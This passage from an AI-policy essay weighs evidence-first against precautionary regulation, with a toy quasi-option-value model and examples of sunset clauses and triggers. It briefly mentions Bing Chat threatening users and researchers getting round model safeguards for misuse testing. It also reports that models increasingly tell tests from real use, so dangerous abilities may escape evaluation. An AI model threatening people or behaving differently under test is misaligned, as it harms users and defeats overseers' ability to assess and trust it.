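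The Commission's argument about expertise is convincing for test methods but much less so for thresholds. An engineer who has built a credit tool is well qualified to say how to plant errors in it, but working for a lender gives nobody special authority over how many good applicants a bank may wrongly refuse. Publishing every participant's employer and clients would take little effort and would keep their expertise on the committee. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if the committee's standards fall short. In February it had no plans to do so, though it said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. To make that threat credible, it needs staff who could write a replacement.

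## How much evidence should policymakers wait for?

A rule with a measurable threshold needs a reliable measurement, which nobody yet has for many AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in a rule that doesn't work, but if it waits for conclusive data, people may suffer irreversible harm.

Rules don't automatically produce the missing evidence either. More than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines for AI already exist, but UN News (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel found that people rarely test whether they work.

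### The case for evidence first

Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and mostly academic colleagues argued for evidence-based AI policy in 2024 and developed the argument in 2025. Their argument has four main premises.

1. Policy works better when it rests on credible evidence, but fields differ in what they accept. Health officials generally want trials or observational data, while economic officials also use theoretical models. AI policy has no settled standard.
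2. The evidence should concern marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with older tools. A chatbot that repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds little.
3. The evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others. In 2025 the group treated scams, bias and sexual images made without consent as present harms. Experts still disagreed widely about AI-assisted biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses.
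4. Governments can speed up the production of evidence, so uncertainty doesn't justify doing nothing.

The group derived its main proposals from the fourth premise. It proposed that governments encourage developers to test models before release, with outside help, and require large companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. It also wanted governments to monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who act in good faith. Researchers need this protection because testing whether someone could misuse a model often means getting round its safeguards, which usually breaks the company's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

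In its 2024 article, the group also said that the risks addressed by "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected to that condition in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

### The case against a high bar

Casper and his co-authors consider evidence indispensable. Their objection is that the available evidence is a biased sample.

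1. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. The company patched the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
2. Researchers study what they can measure. It is easy to check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and much harder to detect subtle differences in how it describes people.
3. A new kind of disaster leaves no record in advance. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.
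4. The companies that regulation would affect employ or fund many of the researchers.
5. A high bar for action therefore favours whoever controls the evidence, because a company can delay a rule by not looking for harm or by not publishing what it finds.

The calculation used earlier for Utah's prescribing pilot also applies to the third premise. Nine flights without a disaster can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

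Casper and colleagues support the fifth premise with historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer, an opponent of climate action, called the science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company, wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

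These precedents show only that people can abuse a call for more evidence. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 more directly supports the claim about who controls the evidence, because the company kept quiet about the German wiki until journalists reported it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the related claim that companies win influence by giving regulators more technical information than anyone else does. The paper analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than nine. The paper found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

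That finding doesn't answer most of the objection, because companies also lobby and testify, and a count of citations can't include test results that a company has kept to itself. But the finding does weaken the position of any company that demands evidence-based rules and then submits little evidence.

### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how developers work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

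All 15 of the paper's goals concern process.

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Build public expertise | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Make developers document their work | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
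| Let others use the documents | Redacted versions for the public and full ones for the authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its competitors' |
| Bring problems to light | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

In February 2025 the paper credited the EU with fully adopting nine of these goals and the US federal government with one. None of the seven jurisdictions it reviewed let courts make the comparison between developers. California, New York and Illinois have since written several of the goals into their laws on frontier models.

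This list includes most of what Bommasani's group wants. Both sides want testing before release, monitoring afterwards, more disclosure and easier access for outside researchers, and both cite tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings. Bommasani and Casper also belong to the same writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to companies, but Bommasani's group listed such ties in 2025.

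They still disagree about what to do if the evidence stays incomplete. Bommasani's group would postpone costly restrictions until the evidence improves. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can justify a delay, but they don't think it always does, and they expect industry to exploit the delay.

### The sceptics' case

Other critics think governments are already acting on too little evidence. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious argues that early rules turn a guess about harm into a fixed constraint before anyone understands the harm's scale or cause. The rules may then block the experiments that would correct the guess, which preserves the uncertainty used to justify them. Engineers also build products around a rule, and undoing that work can be harder than repealing the rule.

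Wrong guesses do happen, and a rule written against the hiring bias of older language models would have been one.

prof serious also worries that early rules protect established companies. An audit that costs $500,000 takes 0.0025% of the annual revenue of a developer with $20 billion, but 10% of a start-up's $5 million. The revenue thresholds in the state laws on frontier models largely avoid this problem. The objection has more force against Colorado's law on automated decisions, which has no such threshold.

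Even the prospect of a rule can discourage investment. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful products, and some of the missing patents might have been for dangerous ones, but the fall is large enough to count as a real loss.

As an alternative, prof serious proposes an observatory that would collect data on how people use AI, receive reports of incidents and near misses, and alert bodies with the power to act quickly. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, similarly call for a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Companies don't always report problems voluntarily, so an observatory would probably need a law that requires them to. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind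 of process rule.

### A simple model of acting and waiting

Suppose a harm would cost society 100 units, and a rule that costs 2 units would halve its probability. If the probability is p, the rule's net benefit is

0.5 × p × 100 − 2

At a 5% chance of harm, the rule saves 2.5 units, which is 0.5 more than it costs, so it is worth adopting. At 3%, it saves only 1.5 units and is not worth adopting. The rule breaks even at 4%, so two experts whose estimates differ by a couple of percentage points can reach opposite conclusions about it.

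Suppose the government can wait a year for better evidence. The 5% is an average of two equally likely figures, 9% and 1%, and a year of research will reveal which is correct. If the government adopts the rule now, the expected gain is still 0.5. If it waits, it will adopt the rule only if the figure turns out to be 9%, for a gain of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The chance of that is one in two, so the expected gain from waiting is 1.25.

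Waiting does better because it avoids paying for a rule against a 1% risk. Economists call this gain quasi-option value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best decision available today. Here it is 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75.

So far the model has assumed that the harm can't happen during the year of waiting. If a share s of the risk falls in that year, and the harm is irreversible, a government that waits loses that part of the protection for good. The value of waiting falls to

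1.25 − 2.25s

The rule may also be reversible. Suppose the government can adopt it now, repeal it after a year if the risk turns out to be 1%, and save 1.5 of the 2 units. The table compares the three choices.

| Share of the risk that falls in the first year | Adopt a permanent rule now | Adopt now, repeal if the risk proves low | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
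| 20% | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |

Acting now is better than waiting if more than a third of the risk falls in the first year and the rule would be permanent. If the government can repeal the rule, the threshold is only a tenth. So if 20% of the risk falls in the first year, the government should act now if it can repeal the rule and wait if it can't. If half the risk falls in the first year, waiting is the worst choice.

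Research can also fail to settle the question, and then, according to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing. In the middle row, if the year's research has only a 50% chance of revealing the true figure, waiting is worth 0.4, and even the permanent rule does better. A disclosure duty that made an answer certain would raise the value of waiting back to 0.8. If the only alternative to waiting were a permanent rule, that duty would be worth up to 0.3 units, even though it would not prevent any harm itself.

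Nobody knows the value of p for something like an AI-assisted biological attack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a future general AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. The model can't provide a value for p, but it does identify other questions that officials may be able to answer, such as how soon the harm could occur and whether a year of research is likely to help.

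Climate policymakers face a similar choice. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* found that the risk of irreversible environmental damage usually outweighed the risk of spending too much on prevention. That result came from an established model of the climate and the economy, and AI policy has no model as well tested.

Some evidence appears only when people use a system. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns by expanding a technology and by letting time pass. Expansion is risky because it is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. They prove that a cap on the technology's growth rate, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows. Utah's staged release of AI prescribing resembles this. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure and limit the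 scale of use, which is feasible for a prescribing service but not for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Which rules need more proof

The break-even probability for any rule is its cost divided by the harm it would prevent if that harm were certain to happen without the rule. The figures below are invented and again assume a harm of 100 units, but they show how much the required evidence can vary.

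| Rule | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even chance of harm | What happens if the rule proves unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, record-keeping and access for researchers | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | The reports show few problems, and lawmakers can repeal the duty |
| A licence before release | 5 | 50% | 10% | Developers lose time on every model, though their applications still inform the regulator |
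| A ban | 20 | 80% | 25% | Nobody may find out, because nobody is using the system |

The sceptics' circularity argument applies to the last column. A needless ban makes it hard to discover that it was needless, whereas a needless reporting duty tends to produce the evidence that it was. But fifteen separate reporting duties could considerably burden a small company, and reports are of little use if the government employs nobody to read them.

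Weak evidence can justify a ban if the possible harm is large enough. If the harm were 1,000 units instead of 100, the ban in the table would be worthwhile at a 2.5% chance. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise proposes that the evidence required should depend on how severe an error would be, whom it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and what the alternatives are. A bank can reconsider a refused loan, so its regulator can often start with records and audits. Restricting the publication of model weights could be reasonable on much weaker evidence, because developers can't recall weights once they are published.

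A licence also requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough, as makers of medical devices do for the FDA, whereas under a reporting law the government must show that a system is dangerous before restricting it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from US states, describes this shift in the burden of proof as the precautionary principle. It found that the reports largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing AI adoption.

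### Review dates, sunset clauses and triggers

Lawmakers can make a rule easier to reverse by deciding in advance when to reconsider it. A review date requires someone to re-examine the rule, which stays in force unless lawmakers change it. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A trigger starts a duty when a stated event occurs, such as a test result.

California's SB 53 provides for a review of its definitions, but the yearly recommendations begin only in 2027, so the review has not changed anything yet.

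Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which governs the office that runs the state's prescribing pilots, was due to expire on 1 May 2025 under a sunset clause. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the date to 1 July 2027. Lawmakers proposed the extension on 24 February and enacted it on 25 March, about five weeks before the deadline, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

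The clause forced a decision, but the two-page bill changes little except the date and contains no findings on whether the Act worked. A sunset clause produces evidence only if the law also requires an evaluation before the vote. Utah will have another chance, since the data for the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) still list 1 July 2027 as the end date.

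In November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying the start of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to its own confirmation that standards and other support were available. The duties would have begun six months after that confirmation for listed uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm CMS. Backstop dates would have applied if the confirmation came late or never. The Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation step and made the backstop dates the fixed dates now in the law, hoping for more clarity and predictability, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

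Companies can plan more easily for a fixed date, but finishing the standards early no longer brings protection forward. Under the trigger, if the Commission had confirmed the standards on 1 February 2027, protection for job applicants would have started on 1 August, four months sooner than under the current law. The backstops were essential to the proposal, because without them anyone who could delay the standards could also have postponed the duties indefinitely.

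The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are also triggers, and some have already led companies to act. During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, the newsletter Transformer explained that such thresholds are appealing because people who disagree about whether a dangerous capability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because its tests had failed to establish that the model was safe, although they had not proved it dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards that year for the same reason.

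A trigger that depends on a test can still fail. The same report warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A law could address this by requiring the safeguards whenever a developer can't show that its test would have detected the ability.
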